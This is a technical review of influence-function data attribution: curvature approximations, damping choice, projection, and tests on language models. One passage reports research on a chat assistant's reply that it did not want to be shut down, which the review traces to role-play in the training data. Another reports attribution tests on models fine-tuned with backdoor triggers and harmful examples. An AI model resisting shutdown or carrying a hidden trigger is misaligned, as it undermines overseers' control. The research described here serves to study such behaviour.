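The individual shares are probably noisy too. Widening the one-layer network from 16 to 32 units raised the block-diagonal step's share of the lost LDS from 9% to 47%, although Hong and colleagues describe the effects of width as small and smooth. They also introduced the approximations in a fixed order, and a different order could give different shares.

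### The claim about K-FAC's eigenvalues

According to the paper's abstract, the mismatch in K-FAC's eigenvalues "accounts for the majority of the error and influence loss". The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC isolates this mismatch, because both matrices have the same eigenvectors. This step causes more than half of the matrix error in five of the eight settings, so the claim about error is roughly right. The claim about influence loss is wrong, because the step never causes more than 46% of the lost LDS and is the largest contributor in only two settings.

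Correcting the eigenvalues is still worthwhile in these networks. It requires another pass through the data but recovers between 18% and 46% of the LDS lost when K-FAC replaces the Hessian. However, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit in small language models.

### Why small matrix errors can do large harm

The error measure and the influence formula give different weights to flat directions. Suppose that H and Ĥ share eigenvectors, with eigenvalues hᵢ and ĥᵢ, and that the training gradient and the output gradient have components gᵢ and mᵢ along them. Then

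matrix error = Σgᵢ²(hᵢ/ĥᵢ − 1)² / Σgᵢ², influence = Σmᵢgᵢ/ĥᵢ

The matrix error weights each direction by the squared size of the gradient along it, which is usually small in flat directions. The influence formula also divides by the eigenvalue, which can make those directions important.

Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 in a sharp direction with eigenvalue 1, and a component of 0.1 in a flat direction with eigenvalue 0.01. Each direction contributes 1 to the true influence, which is 2. Doubling the sharp eigenvalue reduces the influence to 1.5, with a matrix error of about 0.25. Doubling the flat eigenvalue instead also reduces it to 1.5, but the matrix error is only 0.0025, a hundred times smaller.

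A large matrix error can also be harmless. If an approximation halves every eigenvalue, its matrix error is 1, the same as if the inverse were replaced with zeros. But every influence score doubles, so the LDS stays the same. Some of K-FAC's error may be this kind of scale error, which would help explain why its share of the lost LDS is smaller than its share of the matrix error. Hong and colleagues did not separate errors of scale from other errors.

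Flat directions may also explain the damage from the Gauss-Newton step, since discarding even a small part of the Hessian can greatly change the inverse of a tiny eigenvalue. In the tests, the discarded part was large relative to the Hessian early in training and shrank as the network learned. This fits with the step's share of the lost LDS falling from 72% to 5%.

### Links between layers

The block-diagonal approximation can hide flat directions completely. If the two weights in the earlier example are in different layers, the approximation ignores the interaction between them. This raises the eigenvalue of their flat direction from 0.1 to 1, so the approximation underestimates any influence that acts through this direction by a factor of ten.

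The block-diagonal approximation drops the entries that link different layers, so it discards more of the matrix in deeper networks. With eight layers of equal size, it keeps only one entry in eight. Hong and colleagues found that the discarded entries made up a much larger part of the Gauss-Newton matrix as they added layers, so the theoretical arguments for ignoring these entries in shallow networks do not seem to apply to deeper ones. The block-diagonal step's share of the lost LDS rose from 9% with one layer to 25% with four, but only to 26% with eight.

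EK-FAC also became less accurate with depth, because the leading eigenvectors of each layer's true block overlapped less and less with the Kronecker eigenvectors. EK-FAC re-measures only the eigenvalues, so it cannot correct errors in the eigenvectors' directions.

### How far the results reach

These experiments used small, fully connected networks and one dataset. They did not include convolutional networks or transformers, whose attention layers and shared weights give the curvature a different structure. They also did not test a diagonal matrix, so they cannot show how much worse it would be than K-FAC.

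The single threshold is another weakness. An eigenvalue of 0.00011 is above the threshold and inverts to 9,091, while an eigenvalue of 0.00009 is below it and contributes nothing. Two matrices that differ slightly near the threshold can therefore give very different influence scores. Hong and colleagues suggest testing thresholds from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in future work, along with a similar range of damping values.

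### An error bound for EK-FAC

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derived a limit on the error in EK-FAC's inverse. They write the true Gauss-Newton matrix as G = QΛQᵀ and the EK-FAC version as Ĝ = QΛ̂Qᵀ, where the columns of Q are eigenvectors and Λ and Λ̂ hold the eigenvalues. With damping λ, the difference between the two inverse products for a vector v is

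Q[(Λ + λI)⁻¹ − (Λ̂ + λI)⁻¹]Qᵀv

Multiplying by Q does not change a vector's length, so the length of this difference is at most

‖(Λ + λI)⁻¹ − (Λ̂ + λI)⁻¹‖ · ‖v‖

where the first factor is the largest error in any inverted eigenvalue. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error depends only on how well its eigenvalues match the true ones.

That conclusion holds only if both matrices have the same eigenvectors Q, an assumption that excludes most of the problem. EK-FAC's eigenvectors each lie within a single layer and have a Kronecker structure. If the true eigenvectors did too, the true matrix would have no links between layers for EK-FAC to drop, and EK-FAC's directions within each layer would be correct.

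The assumption also makes the eigenvalues correct. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each of its eigenvectors u as the average of (uᵀ∇L)², which equals uᵀGu when the labels come from the model. If u is a true eigenvector, uᵀGu is its true eigenvalue. The bound would then be zero, apart from sampling error, so it leaves out the block-diagonal and eigenvector errors. Together, these errors caused 37% to 57% of the lost LDS in seven of the eight settings in the table, and 11% in the other.

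Zhu and Cangelosi also argue that EK-FAC is much more accurate for large models than LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used. But in their own error bound for LiSSA, everything except the noise from random batches shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. EK-FAC has no equivalent way to improve, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the error from Kronecker factoring remains even with unlimited data. EK-FAC may still be more accurate when compute is limited, but the bound doesn't prove it. Zhu and Cangelosi report an LDS of 0.43 to 0.50 on four image datasets, but their experiments don't compare the two methods.

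### Using EK-FAC to speed up an exact solver

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined the two approaches. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it step by step. To find t = (G + λI)⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the output of interest, it repeats the update

t ← t − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G̃ + λI)t − v]

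Here P is the EK-FAC matrix, G̃ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for a random batch of training examples, and α is the step size. The expression in square brackets measures how far t is from solving the equation. Starting from t = 0 with α = 1, the first update gives (P + λI)⁻¹v, which is EK-FAC's answer. Apart from batch noise, later updates stop changing t only when (G + λI)t = v. Errors in P therefore affect how quickly the method converges but not the answer it converges to.

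The speedup comes from flat directions. Suppose the matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, with no damping. Without P, the sharp direction limits α to about 1, so each update removes 0.1% of the error in the flat direction, and 90% of it remains after 100 updates. If P estimates the flat eigenvalue as 0.002, each update removes half the error in that direction, and less than 0.1% remains after ten. In practice, random batches require smaller steps. ASTRA ran for 200 updates on most datasets and 300 on the language model, while LiSSA can need thousands.

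Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA in seven settings. They measured the LDS on 100 random halves of each training set, with 10 to 100 seeds per half.

| Data | Model | Training examples | Models retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Four-layer network | 896 | 10,000 |
| Parkinson's disease measurements | Four-layer network | 5,280 | 10,000 |
| MNIST digits | Four-layer network | 6,144 | 5,000 |
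| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | Four-layer network | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST with 30% random labels, stopped early | Four-layer network | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 5,000 |
| WikiText-2 passages | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,656 | 1,000 |

ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting, with the same damping for both. Its influence functions reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings. Ensembling, which averages the scores from models trained with different seeds, often raised this to 0.6.

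The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where ASTRA with ensembling scored 0.6 compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so EK-FAC must also assume that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same everywhere. These extra assumptions plausibly explain why correcting EK-FAC helped most on this network.

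A more accurate inverse helps less when something else limits the predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only with ensembling. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training was the main source of error there until averaging reduced it. They also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, a method that follows an example's effect through several stages of training. Improving the inverse in SOURCE raised the LDS, but they found no evidence that improving another term that also relies on EK-FAC made a difference.

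One experiment directly tested the role of flat directions on the two ordinary clothing and digit datasets. After each update, it kept only the part of the solution along directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which was varied from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. Keeping only the sharp directions lowered the LDS substantially. The sharp directions also converged first, and the LDS continued to rise while the flatter ones were still converging. The split between sharp and flat directions is approximate because the experiment used EK-FAC's eigenvectors in place of the true ones, which would have taken too much computation to find.

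Slow progress in flat directions may help explain LiSSA's poor record. LiSSA should be more accurate than EK-FAC because it does not assume any structure in the matrix, yet in some published comparisons it has done worse than a plain dot product of gradients. Wang and colleagues found that LiSSA's LDS was very sensitive to the step size. The best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets, whereas 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all four.

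ASTRA adds a few hundred updates for each output to be explained, although it can reuse the same EK-FAC matrix each time. These updates are often a small part of the total computation, because searching for influential examples also requires the gradient of every training example.

Solving the equation accurately is not enough if the matrix contains too little information. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes a calculation over about 600 million weights in a model of images and text. The empirical Fisher came from only 32 examples, so it could describe the curvature along at most 32 directions. In every other direction, the damped inverse divided by λ. Although the solver was accurate, the result for most of the test gradient was the same as using no curvature.

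## How the damping term changes the answer

Changing the damping constant λ can change which training example gets the highest influence score, even when the model, the data and the curvature matrix stay the same.

### From inverse curvature to a gradient comparison

Along each eigenvector of the curvature matrix, let hᵢ be the eigenvalue, gᵢ the component of the training example's gradient, and mᵢ the component of the query gradient (the gradient of the output that the user wants to explain). The damped score is

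influence = Σ mᵢgᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

If an eigenvalue hᵢ is much larger than the damping term λ, the multiplier 1/(hᵢ + λ) is close to 1/hᵢ, and damping hardly matters. If hᵢ is much smaller than λ, the multiplier is close to 1/λ regardless of the curvature. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all directions have nearly the same multiplier, so the scores rank examples as a plain dot product of the gradients would.

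Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 0.1).

| λ | Sharp multiplier | Flat multiplier | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

Without damping, B is ten times as influential as A. They are equally influential at λ = 0.1, and A is five times as influential as B at λ = 1.

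*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) describes the choice of λ as a trade-off, in which a large λ makes the calculation more stable but biases it away from the true inverse. In the example, estimating the flat eigenvalue as 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises B's undamped score from 10 to 100. With λ = 0.1, the same error only raises the score from 0.91 to 0.99, but both values are less than a tenth of the correct undamped score.

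The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the loss. If a programmer multiplies the training loss by ten, perhaps by summing over words instead of averaging, the eigenvalues become 10 and 0.1 and the training gradients grow tenfold. The undamped scores are still 1 and 10, but with λ = 0.1, A now scores 0.99 and B scores 5, so they no longer tie. Copying λ from another paper is therefore as risky as copying the penalty strength in EWC.

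Damping can cause instability if the matrix has negative eigenvalues, as the full Hessian of a network often does. For an eigenvalue of −0.1, raising λ from 0.09 to 0.11 changes the multiplier from −100 to +100. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem.

### How much λ changes the LDS

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the LDS depends on λ and other settings. It tested influence functions with the Hessian inverted by conjugate gradient, by LiSSA, or explicitly for the last layer only. It also tested TRAK and LoGra, which compress the gradients before inverting a curvature matrix, and TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points in training and uses no curvature.

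The three benchmarks were a small network on MNIST digits, a ResNet-9 on two classes of photographs, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. In each test, Wang and colleagues varied one or two settings, kept the others at the original papers' defaults, and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models.

Raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient. ASTRA's largest gain over EK-FAC was a little smaller. But some of the threefold rise may come from the solver, because conjugate gradient ran for only ten steps by default and converges faster when λ is larger.

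The default damping values are 0 for TRAK, 10⁻⁵ for explicit inversion, 10⁻³ for LiSSA and LoGra, and 10⁻² for conjugate gradient. A benchmark that runs every method at its default therefore partly compares these values.

The best settings also differed between benchmarks. In the clearest example that Wang and colleagues give, computing the scores from the network after five epochs of training gave the best LDS on the digits but a poor one on the photographs.

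### Why TRAK seemed to get worse with more dimensions

TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which projects it down to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The TRAK paper reports that the LDS fell when the projection had too many dimensions, and it leaves the drop unexplained. The drop is surprising because a larger projection preserves more of the gradient, which should improve the scores.

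Wang and colleagues trace the fall to the damping term λ, which TRAK sets to zero by default. At 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly when λ was low. When they tuned λ, the larger projections gave the best LDS. They argue that a matrix with more dimensions is closer to singular, so its inverse is more sensitive to λ.

Projecting gradients onto few dimensions also acts as a kind of damping. In the two-direction example, suppose the projection adds the two coordinates and divides by √2, leaving one number per gradient. The projected curvature is the average of 1 and 0.01, or 0.505, so the flat direction has disappeared. With λ = 0, A now scores 1.98 and B scores 0.198, so they rank as they do under heavy damping. Keeping both dimensions brings back the eigenvalue of 0.01, along with any error in estimating it.

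Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, work out how many dimensions a projection needs. Without damping, it preserves all the scores only if it has at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has non-zero eigenvalues. In a large network, that is roughly the number of training examples. With damping, the requirement depends on the effective dimension:

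effective dimension = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

Each direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension if its eigenvalue is far above the damping term λ, and almost 0 if it is far below. In the example, the effective dimension is 2 with no damping, 1 at λ = 0.1 and 0.51 at λ = 1. The number of projected dimensions must grow in proportion to the effective dimension and to 1/ε², where ε sets the permitted error.

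The guarantee is loose for flat directions. It limits the error to ε times √(I(g)·I(m)), where I(g) = Σgᵢ²/hᵢ is the undamped influence of a gradient on itself. In example B, I(g) is 1 and I(m) is 101, so even ε = 0.1 allows an error of 1.0, which is larger than B's score of 0.91 at λ = 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that both gradients lie in directions where the measured curvature is non-zero. A new query's gradient may have a component outside those directions, which contributes nothing to the exact score, but a random projection mixes it with the other directions. Hu and colleagues' bound on the resulting error contains a term in 1/λ², so halving λ can almost quadruple the bound.

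These results explain why one has to choose λ and the projection size together. They do not show which λ best predicts retraining, because they only compare the projected and unprojected scores at the same λ.

### Choosing λ without retraining

Choosing λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest LDS requires the retraining that influence functions are supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues looked for a way to choose λ that needs only the trained model.

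They first replaced the rank correlation in the LDS with an ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size. Unlike a rank correlation, this changes smoothly with λ, so one can calculate its slope. They then proved that the correlation is still rising with λ whenever a certain quantity is greater than

ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), with t_k = Σ hᵢmᵢ²/(hᵢ + λ)ᵏ

Here the eigenvalues hᵢ come from the empirical Fisher. ξ measures how evenly damping treats the directions that matter to a query. It is the average multiplier divided by the root-mean-square multiplier, with each direction weighted by hᵢmᵢ²/(hᵢ + λ). If all the multipliers are equal, as in a plain gradient comparison, ξ is 1. If a few flat directions have far larger multipliers than the rest, ξ is close to 0.

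The other side of the inequality depends on how retrained models behave, so it is not available. Wang and colleagues replace it with a constant. They compute ξ for a range of λ values, average it over a set of test examples, and choose the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

In the two-direction example, ξ is 0.71 without damping, falls to 0.51 near λ = 0.05, and rises to 0.99 at λ = 1. The rule would give a λ of about 0.05, where B still leads by 1.67 to 0.95. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ξ moved in only one direction as λ changed, and it changed sharply around 0.5, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

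The theory supports the rule only in part. Even with both sides of the inequality, one would learn where increasing λ is sure to help, but not where it stops helping. Wang and colleagues also prove that some damping beats none, under assumptions that they admit do not always strictly hold:

- The test example's gradient is spread over the eigenvectors in roughly the same proportions as the training gradients.
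- The average training gradient, weighted by each example's true effect on the output, is small along flat directions.
- Some combination of weight changes can reproduce the pattern of true effects to first order.
- The almost undamped scores already point the right way, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is tiny.

The constant of 0.5 is an empirical choice, justified by how well it worked in six settings rather than derived from the argument above. Four settings used MNIST, with logistic regression or a small network and different projection sizes. Of the other two, one used a ResNet-9 on photographs and the other used a Music Transformer, which models piano music.

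In most of these settings, the rule's λ gave a much higher LDS than no damping, often close to the best available. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the theory covers a slightly different formula. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues set λ to the eigenvalue at a fixed position in the spectrum, such as the median, but no single position worked well in every setting. The shape of the LDS curve changed little when they retrained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the data.

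This makes the rule a better starting point than a copied default. But all the tests used the LDS, and a λ that does well on large random subsets may not be best for finding the few examples that matter most to a query.

### Less sensitive cases

Some results depend much less on λ. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, predicted the effect of removing whole groups of similar examples. The usual method adds up the individual scores. Theirs also includes the curvature of the output being explained:

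effect of removal ≈ (1/N)∇mᵀu + (1/2N²)uᵀH_m u

Here u is the sum, over the removed examples, of the damped inverse times each example's gradient, and H_m is the matrix of second derivatives of the output m. The extra term accounts for redundancy between similar examples.

When Heo and colleagues varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 on two image datasets, this formula's rank correlation with retraining stayed nearly constant, and the simple sum's was somewhat less stable. The formula was more stable even though u appears twice in its second term. If heavier damping halved u, the first term would halve but the second would fall to a quarter. The choice of formula mattered more than the damping, since the extra term raised the correlation by up to 0.67 across six datasets and models.

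However, the sweep covered only a twentyfold range, while a hundredfold change tripled the LDS in Wang and colleagues' test. Heo and colleagues also went outside the sweep's range. They used λ = 0.01 to predict the effect of removing groups but 0.5 to select training data for a similar small network, and they do not explain the difference.

### Damping as a pull towards the trained weights

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids inverting a matrix, but λ reappears in another form. The method explores weights near the trained weights θ_s by sampling from the distribution

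p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²)

L is the average training loss, nβ sets how much the loss counts, and γ sets the strength of a pull towards θ_s. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps and records the output of interest and the loss on each training example. An example's influence score is the covariance between its loss and that output, apart from a sign convention.

If the loss is quadratic, the samples follow a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is (nβH + γI)⁻¹. To leading order, the score is then

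(1/nβ)∇mᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), with λ = γ/(nβ)

This is the damped influence function up to an overall scale. The sampled version can also pick up effects beyond the quadratic approximation.

The paper's experiments used γ from 300 to 50,000 and nβ from 10 to 2,000. By the formula above, the equivalent λ ranges from 3.5 for one set of language-model experiments to 100 for an image classifier. In a retraining test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the equivalent λ was 50, while the EK-FAC scores used damping of 10⁻⁸. The two methods nevertheless reached a similar LDS, and both beat a plain gradient comparison. Either this network has important eigenvalues well above 50, or the sampler did not behave as the quadratic formula predicts, and the experiments don't show which.

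On the photographs, the LDS was stable for γ from 1,000 to 100,000, provided the sampler had settled. It was much more sensitive for Pythia-14M, a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, where the best LDS after a wide search was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain gradient comparison. The paper attributes the gap to sampling difficulties and acknowledges that there is not yet a rigorous way to choose β and γ.

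Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the same method to follow influence during training. Their toy network learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog confirmed the pattern.

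Lee and colleagues chose the settings for their main figure, including γ, because those settings matched retraining best, so the close agreement is partly a result of the selection. The change of sign is better supported, because it also appears in retraining itself and in a separate mathematical analysis of the network. Lee and colleagues saw similar changes with the ordinary damped formula when they varied λ from a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to ten times that value. Tying λ to the eigenvalues at least removes the dependence on the scale of the loss.

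### Whether λ has a correct value

λ may be more than a free setting. In the proximal reading described earlier, it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the trained weights. It can also represent weight decay. If training includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², the Hessian of the full objective already contains λI, and λ is known exactly.

Damping can also be interpreted as a limit on training time. Ma and Nyarko estimate influence by giving one example slightly more weight, taking T gradient steps of size η from the trained weights, and comparing the result with a run that gives it slightly less. Along a perfectly flat direction, the multiplier after T steps is ηT, the same as with damping of λ = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.03, their scores levelled off after about 200 steps, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.17 before any explicit damping. A real training run also has limited time to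 move along flat directions, so capping their influence is realistic.

λ may even determine which question the score answers. For a photograph of a lemon, EK-FAC and the Bayesian method gave images of oranges opposite signs. *Bayesian Influence Functions* suggests that both could be right. At a coarse level, any fruit helps the model recognise fruit, while at a finer level oranges make lemons harder to identify. The paper proposes varying γ and β to study influence at different levels, but it did not test whether they explain this disagreement.

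These interpretations give different values. In Heo and colleagues' data-selection experiment, weight decay was 0.03 and damping was 0.5, about 17 times as large. Researchers tune λ against retraining results or use a rule whose threshold came from such tests. If λ had one correct value, they should be able to calculate it before looking at any retraining results. λ has a clear meaning once the question and the scale of the loss are specified, but so far that meaning has not been enough to determine its value.

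### Choosing λ when nobody can retrain

People who use influence functions for safety often want to know which training documents caused a particular behavior in a large language model. They cannot retrain the model 50 times to compare values of λ. Full retraining tests were considered prohibitive even for the Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion weights, so the Bayesian method was compared there only on running time and memory. Tuning λ on a small model and copying the value is unreliable because the best settings differ between models and datasets.

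Damping may also hide the influence these users care about most. Curvature is an average over the training data, so a direction that affects only rare examples tends to be flat. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1 on one example in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its eigenvalue is 0.001, and its undamped multiplier is 1,000. With λ = 0.1 the multiplier falls to 9.9, so damping removes 99% of the influence through that direction. A rare harmful behaviour could depend on directions like this, but so could much of the noise, and it is hard to tell them apart without retraining.

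Choosing the λ that gives the most plausible list of documents is circular. Heavy damping favours examples whose gradients resemble the query's, and these often look relevant whether or not they caused the behaviour.

A more useful check is to compute the scores for several values of λ. With EK-FAC this adds little work, because the eigenvectors and eigenvalues stay the same and one pass through the training gradients can be enough for all the values. If the top documents change across a reasonable range of λ, the ranking depends on a setting the user cannot verify. A stable ranking is more reassuring, but the check would miss errors in the eigenvectors, since every value of λ uses the same ones.

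## Data attribution in language models

Few developers can retrain a large language model to check its influence scores, so researchers have tested the scores indirectly or on smaller models. In the most careful test so far, using K-FAC was clearly better than using no curvature for finding the sentences from which a model learned a point of grammar, but correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues made almost no difference. In another study, rescaling every gradient to the same length improved the results more than any curvature matrix did.

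### EK-FAC on a model with 52 billion weights

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions had 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study four Anthropic language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights.

EK-FAC suited these models partly because it reduces an error in K-FAC that does not arise in simpler networks. A language model applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word), so the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens. A passage of T tokens has T times the curvature of one token if the tokens' gradients are independent, and T² times if they are identical. The passages had 512 tokens, so assuming independence could underestimate the curvature in some directions by a factor of up to 512. Grosse and colleagues assumed independence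 when they computed K-FAC's eigenvectors, but they re-measured the eigenvalues from the gradients of whole passages.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) computed influence only for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. This was simpler, feed-forward layers hold most of a model's weights, and earlier work had traced factual knowledge to them.

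"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checks its scores against the PBRF, the local response described earlier, because retraining would have taken too much compute. On the 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. The paper does not repeat the check on the larger models, and it acknowledges that the check leaves open how well the PBRF describes real training.

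The best-known result concerns a chat assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer regrets that its crew cannot stay. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that this kind of role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning.

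Both conclusions describe the top-ranked passages, so they depend on the ranking being right. The comparison between models also assumes that errors in the ranking do not change with model size. For the largest models, however, Grosse and colleagues used a coarser approximation, splitting each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory. This would probably make the top passages look less relevant, so it probably doesn't explain why the largest model's looked more relevant.

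"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" sets aside high-ranking passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. The researchers say they don't know whether such passages reflect errors or real influence. The published lists of influential passages therefore depend partly on what looked plausible.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. This finding depends less on the overall ranking of passages, because many errors in the curvature would affect both versions alike. The paper also found that influence is spread evenly from the lower to the upper layers. That finding relies on the block-diagonal approximation, which allows the total influence to be split into one part per layer.

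### Influence functions on fine-tuned chat models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on mixtures of data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then tested whether influence scores could identify the examples behind a given output.

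The table shows how often each method's top-ranked training example was of the expected kind for Llama 2. The methods are a gradient dot product, two methods that use curvature (LiSSA and DataInf), and a baseline, RepSim, which ignores gradients and compares the model's internal activations at the last token of each text.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
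| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion, out of five | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same way of altering a sentence, out of ten | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem, out of ten | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with one trigger phrase | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Same backdoor trigger, out of five | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

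The expected answer is well founded for the harmful examples. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after training on harmless data alone and with about 90% after training on a mixture of harmless and harmful data, so the harmful examples must have caused the change. For the emotion and sentence tasks, models trained on the examples RepSim selected did better than models trained on the examples the influence scores selected.

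Li and colleagues offer three explanations: errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a mismatch between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

Their evidence for the first is that LiSSA scored almost the same as the dot product. They argue that if a Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, its damped inverse is close to I/λ, which ranks examples as a dot product would. But their proof holds only if every eigenvalue is small compared with λ, and having few curved directions does not guarantee that. Along a direction with eigenvalue 1, with λ = 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by 0.91, while I/λ multiplies it by 10. The few curved directions also matter most, because training gradients tend to lie in them.

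A simpler explanation is that LiSSA ran for only ten steps, compared with 5,000 in Koh and Liang's experiment, so its result had little chance to move away from the dot product. DataInf has a different flaw. It inverts each example's curvature and then averages the results, when it should invert the average curvature. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 0 on half the examples and 2 on the rest, the correct multiplier with λ = 0.1 is 0.91, but DataInf gives 5.24. Li and colleagues tested only these two poor inverses and not K-FAC or EK-FAC, so their results don't show that a good inverse would fail.

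During fine-tuning, the accuracy of DataInf and the dot product rose and fell together, while RepSim stayed accurate. This instability probably came from the gradients, which DataInf and the dot product both use, rather than from the curvature approximation. The experiment doesn't show that poor convergence caused the instability.

The third explanation has the weakest support. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far from the original model (a distance of 0.13), but only the harmful data changed the model's behaviour much. This result is consistent with the influence formula, which accounts for the shift's direction as well as its length.

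### Rescaling the gradients

Li and colleagues' formula also omits unit normalisation, which mattered a great deal in another study. Unit normalisation divides each gradient by its length, so that the score depends only on the gradient's direction. Without it, an example with a very large gradient can get a high score for almost any query.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the effect of this step. Their method, TrackStar, divides each weight's gradient by a diagonal curvature estimate left over from training and compresses the resulting gradient vector to 65,536 numbers. It then corrects the compressed gradients with a block-diagonal matrix built from their outer products, and normalises them.

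Tests of parts of the method used 5,415 facts and a model with 8 billion weights, with a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each fact. The first score in the table is the average, across facts, of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1. The second is the average increase in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a retrieved sentence.

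| Method | Finding the fact | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Normalised | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Normalised, diagonal curvature | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Normalised, block-diagonal curvature | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Normalised, both | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |

Normalisation gives the largest gain on both measures. Curvature gives a useful further gain on the second, but using both matrices is hardly better than using the block-diagonal one alone. The full TrackStar method gains more by mixing the queries' own gradients into the matrix, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of the question.

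These results cast some doubt on an earlier argument for EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues found that a plain dot product returned passages with no noticeable connection to the query, while EK-FAC returned passages that shared words with it. Their dot product was not normalised, so some of EK-FAC's advantage may have come from reducing the effect of large gradients, which normalisation does without a curvature matrix.

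### Removing grammar and facts from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues compared curvature matrices on models small enough to retrain. They trained GPT-2-type models with 125 or 356 million weights on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. They then used automatic filters to remove one grammatical construction from the text, and trained a second model on what was left. There were four constructions, each tested with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences:

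- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which usually need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore")
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "all cars")
- word order after a question word, known as a wh-island effect ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")

The attribution test used only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. It scored up to 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the removed construction, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim compares gradients without using curvature, and BM25 is a standard text-search method that matches words.

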